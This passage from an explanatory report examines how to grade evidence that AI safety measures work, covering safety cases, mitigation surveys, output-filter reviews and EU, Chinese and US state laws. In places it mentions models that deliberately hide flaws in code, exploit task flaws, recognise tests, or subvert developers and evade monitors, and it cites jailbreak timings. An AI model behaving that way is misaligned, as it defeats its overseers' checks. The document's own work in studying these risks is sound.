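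A grade of very low means that nobody can yet say how much harm the methods prevent, though they may still work in real products. The grade could rise quickly if an outside laboratory tested one of them on a commercial chatbot in a randomised rollout.

### The safety case as an alternative

The main alternative to ranking evidence is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) traces it to industries such as energy and petrochemicals, where safety used to mean following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that such rules did not make developers consider the safety of the whole system.

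A safety case has four parts. The objectives set out what "safe enough" means, and the arguments explain why the system meets them. Evidence supports the arguments, and the scope gives the conditions under which the case holds. In one example from Buhl and colleagues, the objective is for the system to have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The scope allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, after which the developer has to write a new case. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise.

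Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments that a developer could make about catastrophic harm:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. It fails simplified versions of the dangerous tasks, for example, even after the developer has trained it to do them.
- Control: the system might be able to cause one, but measures such as monitoring would stop it.
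- Trustworthiness: the system could cause one, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as AI systems become more powerful. An output filter would normally support a control argument, and adversarial training a trustworthiness argument. A control argument assumes that some users and models will use the best strategy they have for causing harm. A red team therefore has to adapt its attacks to try to defeat the filter, and the developer has to show that the red team is about as good as real attackers.

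Clymer and colleagues also rated sixteen safety case arguments on how practical they are now, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three.

#### Evidence from behaviour, internals and training

Wasil and colleagues sort the evidence that an AI system is safe into three kinds. Behavioural evidence concerns a model's outputs, cognitive evidence concerns its internal workings, and developmental evidence concerns how the developer built it. All the evidence in Chen and colleagues' study is behavioural, and so are most of the test results that companies advertise.

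Wasil and colleagues describe a behavioural test called a "sandwiching" experiment, in which a novice trains a model by giving it feedback and an expert then checks whether the model learned the task or only learned to give answers the novice would believe. For cognitive evidence, a regulator could ask developers to predict how a model will behave in new situations, to test whether they understand it. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no case in which research on models' internal mechanisms had meaningfully strengthened an argument that a system was safe.

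They want developers to show that risks stay below limits set by a regulator. One of their illustrative limits is a one in 100,000 chance that AI-enabled biological weapons create a major global security risk. Nobody can run trials of that, so any such claim has to rest on reasoning from smaller facts. This is the best reason to use a safety case, but it is also a weakness, because small doubts add up. If a case depends on five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%.

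#### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

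The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main safeguards. Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, attack their own isolated test environments to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. They should also track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block a run. The guidelines do not cover deployment.

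Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run (IT之家, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage.

These are sensible precautions, but a developer could adopt all of them and still not have a safety case as Buhl and colleagues define it. Their definition requires an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, not just a checklist of good practices. The managers with a veto also work for the company that wants to finish the run.

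Later, in November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. This looks more like a safety case, because each claim could turn out to be false and needs its own evidence.

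#### Choosing between them

Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, although most practitioners think they are. Critics say that safety cases create false confidence, because a good one is hard to write and review. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers should also read a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that auditors should be able to revoke a certificate when new evidence undermines it.

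The choice depends partly on what is being decided. Graded evidence suits a rule that covers every chatbot, while a safety case suits the approval of one powerful model because a safety case considers all the safeguards together. A regulator can also use both. If reviewers graded the evidence behind each claim in a safety case, they could see when a claim essential to the argument depended on a benchmark that the developer had run itself.

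### Objections to ranking evidence

A ranking may favour techniques for addressing failures that are easy to test. Researchers can measure sycophancy in an afternoon, but Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only when an agent has been working for days. If regulators and insurers preferred techniques with high grades, more money would go to those that address failures researchers already understand.

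A partial remedy is to list every important outcome, including those with no evidence to grade. The review of flight stockings kept a row for deaths and clots in the lungs although it had no estimate for them, so readers could see what was missing. A cheap precaution against a terrible harm may also be worth requiring even if the evidence for it earns a low grade. Researchers would still have reason to prefer projects that will earn good grades, so a regulator would probably have to fund work on the outcomes that lack evidence.

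Another objection is that a ranking gives too little weight to understanding. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Seals on the shuttle's rockets had eroded on earlier flights without causing a catastrophe, and Feynman argued that these flights did not guarantee that the next one would be safe unless engineers completely understood the problem. A long run of successful tests of an AI system could mislead people in the same way.

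Understanding why a technique works has a place in the scheme because it helps reviewers judge indirectness. With that knowledge, engineers can say whether the technique will work on another model. For example, anyone who reads the code that caps refunds at $100 can see that replacing the chatbot will not affect the cap. But a plausible mechanism should not earn a high grade by itself, as the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm showed.

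The last objection is that grades will be out of date almost as soon as reviewers publish them. A review that takes a year to write could describe models that nobody uses any more. Benchmarks also go out of date. Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks on which the original model scored below 0.9, and they expect to need new ones as models improve.

Grades therefore need a date and a model version, as certificates do, but the rules for grading should last much longer than the grades. For example, a test run by the seller will still be less trustworthy than one run by an outsider, whatever models look like in 2030.

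## Published reviews of which safety measures work

A regulator or insurer who wants to know whether output filters prevent harm would need an evidence base, meaning a published and maintained collection of studies with certainty grades. Doctors have Cochrane reviews for questions like whether flight stockings prevent clots. Three large efforts to survey AI safety measures provide part of what regulators and insurers need. They record what public bodies and researchers recommend, how experts describe the evidence, and what experts believe, but none systematically estimates how much harm a measure prevents.

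### What the AI collections record

The MIT AI Risk Mitigation Database holds the 831 measures that *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* sorts into categories. Its compilers drew on 13 documents from 2023 to 2025, each of which sets out a structured list of measures. They started with documents they knew, followed the references, and searched for work by prominent authors and organisations. Two government documents, one American and one British, supplied 373 of the entries (45%).

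The counts show what the documents' writers were thinking about. Testing and auditing has 127 entries, risk management 125, content safety controls (the group that would include output filters) 22, and model alignment nine. Sixteen entries, including "avoiding hype", fit no category. Four of the 13 documents don't link their measures to any particular risk, so a reviewer testing those measures would have to guess which harm to count. The compilers did not assess effectiveness, cost or how measures affect one another, so a firm can use the database to check for measures it has overlooked, but not to choose between two measures.

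The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a table with a sentence or two on the strengths and weaknesses of each of 17 technical safeguards. It describes filtering inputs and outputs as "a very effective way to reduce accidental harms and misuse risks", although filters need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. The only citation for "very effective" is a 2023 paper by Greenblatt and colleagues, who tested ways to catch a model that deliberately hides flaws in the code it writes. That is very different from an accidental harm such as a chatbot inventing refunds. With a certainty grade, readers could see whether a judgement like this is based on one study or many.

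The report acknowledges the lack of data on how safeguards perform in real use. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update from the previous November, attributes this partly to developers changing their models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions. The update also reports that skilled attackers still get past safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts. But this figure comes from developers' own results and has no comparison with the same models without safeguards, so it shows how much risk remains but not how much the safeguards removed.

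*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts, out of 303 contacted. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, including disruption of critical infrastructure and harmful discrimination.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective (lowest and highest across the four risks) |
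|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

These percentages measure agreement, not the size of an effect. An expert who expects filters to cut harm by 10% and one who expects 90% could both tick "agree". Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions let respondents judge all the measures under the same conditions, but they exclude the most common reasons for failure. Only six of the 76 respondents worked in industry, where people know most about how such measures fail in practice.

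The three collections are also not fully independent. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and the survey by Uuk and colleagues are among MIT's 13 documents, and the survey took some of its measures from other documents in that set. A measure that appears in all three may therefore come from a single original recommendation.

### What a review of cybersecurity controls found

Companies have spent heavily on cybersecurity controls (protective measures), although no authority collects the evidence and ranks them. A 2021 review of academic studies concluded that they could not show which controls reduce harm. Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) made more progress on this question, mainly by including reports from insurers and security companies, which can see incidents that firms never make public.

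Woods and Seymour relied on earlier systematic reviews for academic work. For insurance, they searched for white papers by insurers, brokers and service providers. For security companies, they searched informally and asked practitioners, because they judged it unfeasible to search a $100 billion industry's marketing material systematically. To be included, a study had to use data from real systems facing real attackers, examine specific controls, and measure an outcome that matters to the whole organisation.

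The requirement for real attackers excludes some studies with impressive results. One tested Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic controls, by drawing 200 known software flaws at random and checking them against four imaginary companies. The controls at least partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137 flaws that affected those companies. But the test assumed that firms install security fixes promptly, and real attackers don't pick flaws at random. A filter's score on a fixed set of prompts has much the same weakness.

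The search produced 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from academia, with 128 statistical results. Woods and Seymour could not average the results because the studies defined controls and outcomes too differently, so they looked for controls that did well in study after study.

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack surface management (shrinking what an attacker can reach, for example by closing unused network ports) | First. In data from the insurance broker Marsh, firms that did not harden their systems were 5.58 times as likely to make a claim as firms that did. The next-best control scored 2.92. |
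| Patch cadence (how quickly a firm installs security fixes) | Second, in data from several companies |
| Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) | Cut the risk to individual accounts by 99% in a Microsoft study, but came last of eleven controls in Marsh's data, at 1.44 |
| Backups | Made no difference to how often firms hit by ransomware paid up |

The results for multi-factor authentication are puzzling. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms may roll it out inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. Another study shows how the type of firm can distort such comparisons. Firms with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware incidents and firms without it in 81%, although a login check doesn't help a firm recover its files. The firms with it were presumably better prepared in general.

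Backups made no difference, but firms that could recover paid less often than those that could not (65% against 84%). Woods and Seymour conclude that implementation matters more than adoption, and that laws requiring specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. Similarly, an AI deployer could comply with a rule requiring an output filter by installing one and setting it so loosely that it blocks almost nothing.

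This evidence has weaknesses, as Woods and Seymour acknowledge. Few of the studies were designed to test cause and effect, and none was a randomised trial. Researchers mostly studied what they could scan from outside a firm's network, so a control may be missing from the top of the ranking only because it is hard to observe. Some companies evaluated their own products. Woods and Seymour are reassured that the evidence favoured routine maintenance over anything a vendor sells. That is fair, but in one study by Marsh and a security-rating company, the only variable that predicted claims better than patch cadence was the rating company's own score.

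### Building a review of output filters

Researchers have started to apply medical review methods to AI. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys ways to specify and enforce limits on AI agents, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) covers failures in safety evaluation. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) covers systems that decide which model should handle a request. It isn't about safety, but it draws on 2,289 studies and adapts the medical review rules in some detail. The experience of conducting that review suggests how a review of output filters would go.

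Reviewers begin with a question precise enough to determine which studies to include. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* uses a standard template of population, intervention, comparison, outcome and context. Here the population is customer-service chatbots, the intervention is an output filter, and the comparison is the same chatbot without one. The outcomes are invented refunds that reach customers and legitimate answers that the filter blocks, both counted per million answers. The context is ordinary use by honest customers, so deliberate attacks need a separate question.

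The next step is the protocol, in which reviewers write down how they will search, what they will include and how they will grade it. They should publish it before they see any results, much as drug companies register their trials. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* lists eight amendments to its protocol. One of them reclassified its comparison of 20 approaches as exploratory, so readers should not treat it as a planned test. The protocol for *EvalSafetyGap* is available only on request from the corresponding author, which makes such changes harder to spot.

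The search should cover academic databases, sellers' test reports, developers' model documentation, and insurers' papers. Reviewers should also ask sellers for unpublished tests, though these data are harder to find. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* leaves out companies' proprietary safety systems, such as those inside OpenAI and Google. A review of output filters with the same gap would miss some of the most widely used filters.

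Two people should then independently extract the data from each study and compare what they recorded. They need the versions of the model and the filter, the filter's setting, the definition of a harmful answer, who paid for the test, and the raw counts of harmful answers caught and harmless ones blocked.

AI tools could speed up these reviews, but they have a mixed record. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* was meant to rely heavily on language models, but the models missed some measures, merged others and occasionally invented them, so people had to check every document again. *GUIDE* (2026), a system for drafting clinical guidelines, has two AI agents grade the evidence separately and calls in human experts when the grades differ. This saves the experts time, but if both agents make the same mistake, their grades match and no expert is called in.

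Reviewers would then like to combine the results into one estimate. *EvalSafetyGap* does not attempt this, because its sources used different benchmarks, judges and assumptions about the attacker. Catch rates are also hard to average because they depend on the false-alarm rate. If one study reports a 95% catch rate with 2% of harmless answers blocked, and another reports 75% with 0.1% blocked, the averages of 85% and about 1% may not match any filter on sale. Both results could even come from the same filter at two settings. Reviewers could ask sellers for catch rates at an agreed false-alarm rate. Failing that, they could compare rankings, as Woods and Seymour did.

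*Not Every Input Needs Everything* starts every comparison between approaches at a grade of low, because researchers choose what to compare their approach with. After the mark-downs, all of these claims ended up at low or very low. Starting at low makes sense for a claim that one filter beats another, since a seller can pick a weak rival. A test of the same chatbot with and without a filter can still start at high. Reviews also need more than one reviewer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* had only one, and it warns readers to bear this in mind when they use its grades.

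The summary for output filters might look like this:

| Outcome | Evidence reviewers could start from | Likely grade | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented refunds that reach customers | Sellers' tests on stored answers | Low | A randomised rollout run by an outsider |
| Legitimate answers blocked | Refusal rates in live use, such as Anthropic's 0.05% for a filter against dangerous requests | Very low | The same figure for shops' chatbots |
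| Successful deliberate attacks | Sellers' tests on fixed prompts | Very low | Adaptive testing by an outsider |
| Compensation and legal claims | None until deployers and insurers share their payout records | No estimate | Records that also show who used a filter, and at what setting |

Even a table with no high grades would be useful. An insurer would see that it had no basis for a large discount, and a regulator with a research budget would know which trial to pay for.

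Finally, reviewers have to keep the review up to date. In a living review, they do this continually as new studies appear. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* ran its full search up to 29 May 2026 and a quicker one up to 30 August, and it treats the later findings only as supporting evidence. A living review could use quicker searches in the same way between full ones. Reviewers would also have to update it whenever somebody published an attack that could change a grade, but they would only have to redo the affected rows.

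### What an evidence base would have to settle

Woods and Seymour collected their studies in 2023 and excluded those from before 2017 because threats such as ransomware had changed so much. A six-year window would be far too long for AI, since it would now include studies from before ChatGPT. A one-year window might leave almost nothing to review. The evidence base could instead keep older studies but rate them as less direct evidence, and pay laboratories to rerun a standard test on each major new model. Rerunning would work for laboratory tests but not for studies of rollouts, which take months. Some measures may also stay useful for a long time, as patching has for decades in cybersecurity.

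Woods and Seymour point out that a company is unlikely to publish a study showing that its own product doesn't work. The base could include failed tests by accepting short reports that no journal would print. It could also list every test that a seller had registered in advance, including those with no results. Sellers would have little reason to register tests unless regulators or insurers refused to count unregistered ones.

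A review showing that a filter misses harmful requests in Swahili would help attackers as well as buyers. In cybersecurity, the US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog lists software flaws that attackers already use, so publishing them gives attackers little new information. A separate government-funded centre helps software companies respond to newly discovered flaws and distribute fixes. An AI evidence base could publish the grade and the general type of failure, keep the working prompts private, and give the developer time to fix the problem. Vetted researchers would need access to the private material, because otherwise nobody could check the grade.

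Delay would do less good with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that their developers can't recall copies or make sure users install an update, so an attack may go on working long after the developer releases a fix.

A review could grade particular filters or only types of filter. Buyers choose between particular filters, so they would want a grade for each. People could compare Covid vaccines in this way (one cut risk by 97% and another by 91%) because doses of each vaccine are identical and doctors give them in the same way. The effectiveness of security products depends much more on how a firm sets them up. Woods and Seymour think the evidence on cause and effect is too uncertain for a central authority to endorse a product or advise against one, and they note that a vendor might sue for defamation. Grading types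 of filter would be safer, but much less helpful to a deployer choosing between products.

Governments are a better source of money for research on which safety measures work than sellers, who have an interest in the results. American agencies paid for much of the public information that firms use to decide what to patch, and Woods and Seymour think this may partly explain why patching works so well. They expect that if governments make incident data public, academics will analyze it without being asked. For output filters, the data would also have to show which deployers had a filter and how they had configured it.

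It seems best to separate grading safety measures from deciding what to do with the grades. Regulators could then require a measure despite its low grade, without anyone pressing the reviewers to raise the grade. The *International AI Safety Report* already works in roughly this way. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, provide its secretariat. An advisory panel with members from 30 countries and three international bodies gives technical feedback, and the report endorses no policy.

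The United Nations has created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members published a preliminary report in July 2026. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes its finding that existing governance instruments "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". Phillips (2026) points out in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* that without the kind of independent assessment that drugs and aircraft go through, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The panel plans a fuller report in 2027, but it also has to cover the economy, human rights, education and much else, so it is poorly placed to grade individual techniques.

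In July 2025, the MIT team announced a full systematic review to follow its database, using peer-reviewed papers, other reports and expert consultation. It planned to review frameworks of recommended measures. This would make the list of recommendations more complete, but collecting and grading the tests of those measures would be a separate project.

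## What current AI laws accept as evidence

Legislators have written AI laws without a graded evidence base to refer to, so the laws accept what companies can already supply. This may be a developer's own test results, a benchmark score, a published safety plan, or an auditor's report that the developer followed its plan. Most of the laws apply only to the few companies that train the largest models, and several cover only catastrophes, so they would do little about a shop's chatbot that promises refunds the shop doesn't offer.

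### What the EU asks of the largest models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, if those models pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

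The Act does not specify how good the tests have to be. The detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily. Its safety and security chapter covers biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation. Suppose a developer relies on a filter to stop its model from helping people make biological weapons. To follow the Code, it would:

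1. Set measurable tiers of risk, defined mainly by what the model can do, and state in outline which safeguards each tier calls for.
2. Test what the model can do at full strength, using a version with as few safeguards as possible and at least as much skill as real misusers would have.
3. Attack the filter with jailbreaks or by retraining the model, and assess how likely the filter is to become less effective.
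4. Compare the risk from the model at full strength with the risk when the safeguards are on, and allow a safety margin.
5. Send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a Model Report. This contains the results, the reasons for accepting the remaining risk, the conditions that would undermine those reasons, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

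The comparison in step 4 comes close to measuring the safeguards' effect, but it covers all of them together. A developer could therefore add a nearly useless filter to a model that already refuses most dangerous requests and still report a large reduction in risk. The Code partly addresses this by requiring deeper testing of any safeguard on which the release decision depends.

The Code also sets a standard of rigour that many of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues would not meet. Tests must be accurate in their own setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. A developer can show this with large enough samples, significance tests, blind labelling and a record of how the test differs from real use. Under the illustrative grading scheme above, a Model Report that met this standard might earn a moderate grade if outsiders repeated the attacks, and a low grade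 if only the developer ran them.

The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", but it sets no pass mark, and each developer sets its own tiers. In Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), a record of a panel discussion, Stephen Clare says the UK's AI Security Institute could find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, within minutes in early 2025. For the latest models, it takes seven to ten hours. One developer could decide that seven hours is robust enough while another required seventy, and both could claim to follow the Code unless the AI Office objected.

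The chapter is more specific about protecting models from theft, listing measures such as multi-factor authentication, background checks and 256-bit encryption. A developer that doesn't use a listed measure has to achieve the same objective another way. But the evidence for a listed measure may be mixed, as it is for multi-factor authentication.

#### Outside evaluators

Developers that sign the Code must also have their models tested by qualified evaluators who don't depend on them financially or operationally, though there are two exemptions from this requirement. The Code's suggested minimum for most tests is 20 business days.

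The first applies when a developer searches early and finds nobody qualified, for instance after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer can then go ahead but must account for the extra uncertainty when assessing risk. This is reasonable while there are few evaluators, though a developer could presumably write a call that few of them could answer.

The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each risk, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must also score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk.

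This exemption saves a lot of work on small variants of existing models, but the reference model may be a weak basis for comparison. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can qualify as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. An exempted model can apparently also become the reference for the next one, once the developer has completed and reported its own assessment. If each of five successive models scored two points higher than the last, and the developer treated each rise as negligible, the fifth would score ten points above the original reference model, which might have been tested by outsiders or not at all.

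After release, developers must give a number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator could compare that version with the released one to measure how much difference the safeguards make, which would be valuable independent evidence. Models that count as similarly safe are also exempt from the access requirement.

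#### Evidence from incidents

The Code requires developers to submit an initial report of a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. They must also analyse the root cause, including any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. Together, these reports would show regulators how safeguards fail in practice, but not how often they succeed, because an attack that a filter stops does not normally lead to an incident.

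#### What signing the Code is worth

The Act gives a formal presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume compliance, only to developers that follow harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists, developers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and those that don't sign have to show it by other means. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes signing as giving developers a "presumption of conformity".

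The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to models or have them recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

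### High-risk systems and harmonised standards

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Setting a threshold in advance prevents a provider from changing it to fit the results. But the provider chooses the threshold, and in most of these uses it also checks its own compliance.

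Harmonised standards could make the evidence requirements much more demanding. If a standard for hiring tools named the test and the maximum acceptable error rate, most providers would probably follow it, because doing so would bring the presumption of conformity. A standard could instead describe how a company should organise its testing, and a provider would then get the same presumption for having a good procedure.

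The EU postponed the rules in large part because the standards have taken longer than planned. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. An ordinary customer-service chatbot is in neither group. The Act mainly requires the chatbot's provider to design it so that customers know they are talking to a machine.

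### China's pass marks

China has set numerical criteria for safety evidence. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file it with the cyberspace authorities. In practice, this covers most general chatbots. The national standard for the assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and builds on a 2024 technical document. It is formally only recommended, but companies that want their filings accepted have good reason to follow it.

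The company has to build three banks of test questions, draw a random sample from each and reach a set score:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw out harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

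The first bank must cover 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. Much of the test therefore measures compliance with political censorship, which has little to do with safety in the sense used here, but the method could work with any list of harms.

With a numerical pass mark, every company knows in advance what it has to achieve, and two officials who look at the same score will reach the same decision. With 1,000 questions, the mark also separates services quite sharply. A service that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of passing, while one that does so 92% of the time would have about a 99% chance. The limit on refusals is especially sensible because it prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything.

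The marks miss several things that matter to a regulator trying to prevent harm:

- **Particular risks.** The standard asks for only 50 questions on some risks and 20 on others. A service that got all 50 questions on one risk wrong and everything else right would still score about 97.5%.
- **Real use.** A service can answer one test question in ten unacceptably and pass. That could mean a handful of bad answers a day or thousands, depending on how often people ask such questions.
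- **Attackers.** The mark comes from stored questions, so it is weak evidence about people who adapt their requests until one works.
- **Repeated attempts.** The company can run the assessment itself. If the service with the 88% rate took five samples and reported the best, its chance of passing would rise from 3% to about 14%.
- **The safeguards.** The test scores the whole service. It can't show whether a good result came from a filter, the model's training or the choice of questions.

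If a service doesn't get through the process, the company can't lawfully offer it to the public. This is a stronger sanction than a fine, and it applies before anyone is harmed. But a hard threshold gives companies a strong incentive to train on questions like those in the bank, and little reason to improve beyond 90%.

### American states: publish a plan and keep to it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar design. Neither state requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety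 Law*, 2026).

The developer decides what to commit to in its framework, and the state can fine it for breaking those commitments. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The value of this system depends on how much developers commit to in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition. The scores involve judgement and cover only what companies had written down, so a company's practice may be better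 than its document. Companies have also revised their frameworks since.

It is very hard to prove that a developer broke a promise to act "as appropriate." Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. Fining companies for breaking their own commitments also rewards those that commit to less. For example, a company would risk a fine if it had promised to delay release when testers beat its filter in under ten hours, but not if it had promised only "robust safeguards."

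These laws restrict what developers can claim. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The FTC's order against Workado is stricter because it requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence before advertising that its detector works.

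### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they keep their promises. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. The auditor's payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

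The auditor gets access to unredacted material and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties. The report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain how the auditor did the work. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

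Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a red team will attack its biological-weapons filter every month, and that it will not release a model whose filter the team beats in under ten hours. The auditor can check the records and report a deviation if the team skipped a month, or if the company released a model whose filter the team beat in four hours. The auditor does not have to repeat the attack or decide whether ten hours is long enough. If the developer promises only "appropriate testing", the auditor may have nothing to report.

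Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes operate as intended. This is an improvement, but a process can operate as intended and still fail to prevent harm.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law treats as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A critical audit report carries no penalty in itself, though it could give the attorney general grounds for a case. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, according to Wilson Sonsini.

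The Act also covers a narrow set of harms. A catastrophic risk has to involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes risks from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, giving the date, why it qualifies and a short description. Unlike the EU's Code, the Act does not require them to explain which safeguards failed. The state will publish anonymised totals from 2029, but these will be little help in judging particular techniques.

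### California's voluntary verifiers

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside checks of AI, as CIO Dive reported. SB 813 creates a role for independent verification organisations (IVOs), AI auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence and transparency. According to a digest published by CalMatters, AB 1405 provides for removing rule-breaking auditors from the registry and referring them to the attorney general.

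Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), companies do not have to hire an IVO before developing or deploying an AI system. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO. Applicants will have to submit their proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, and designated IVOs will have to report on their methods each year. The agency could use this process to reject an IVO that relies on a poor surrogate outcome, but the law does not say how good a method has to be.

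The law gives companies a small legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can present the audit in court, and the injured person can reply that the auditor tested an older version or never looked for the failure that caused the injury. A court might well have admitted such an audit even without the new law. A company is also not liable merely because it failed to meet one of the standards.

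Supporters of IVOs had proposed something much stronger. At the panel that Digital Watch recorded, Shana Mansbach of the think tank Fathom argued for a rebuttable presumption that a verified company had met a heightened standard of care. A court would have assumed that the company had taken enough care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek verification, but it would also have made the quality of the tests far more important, because a presumption based on a weak benchmark could defeat the claims of people the system had harmed.

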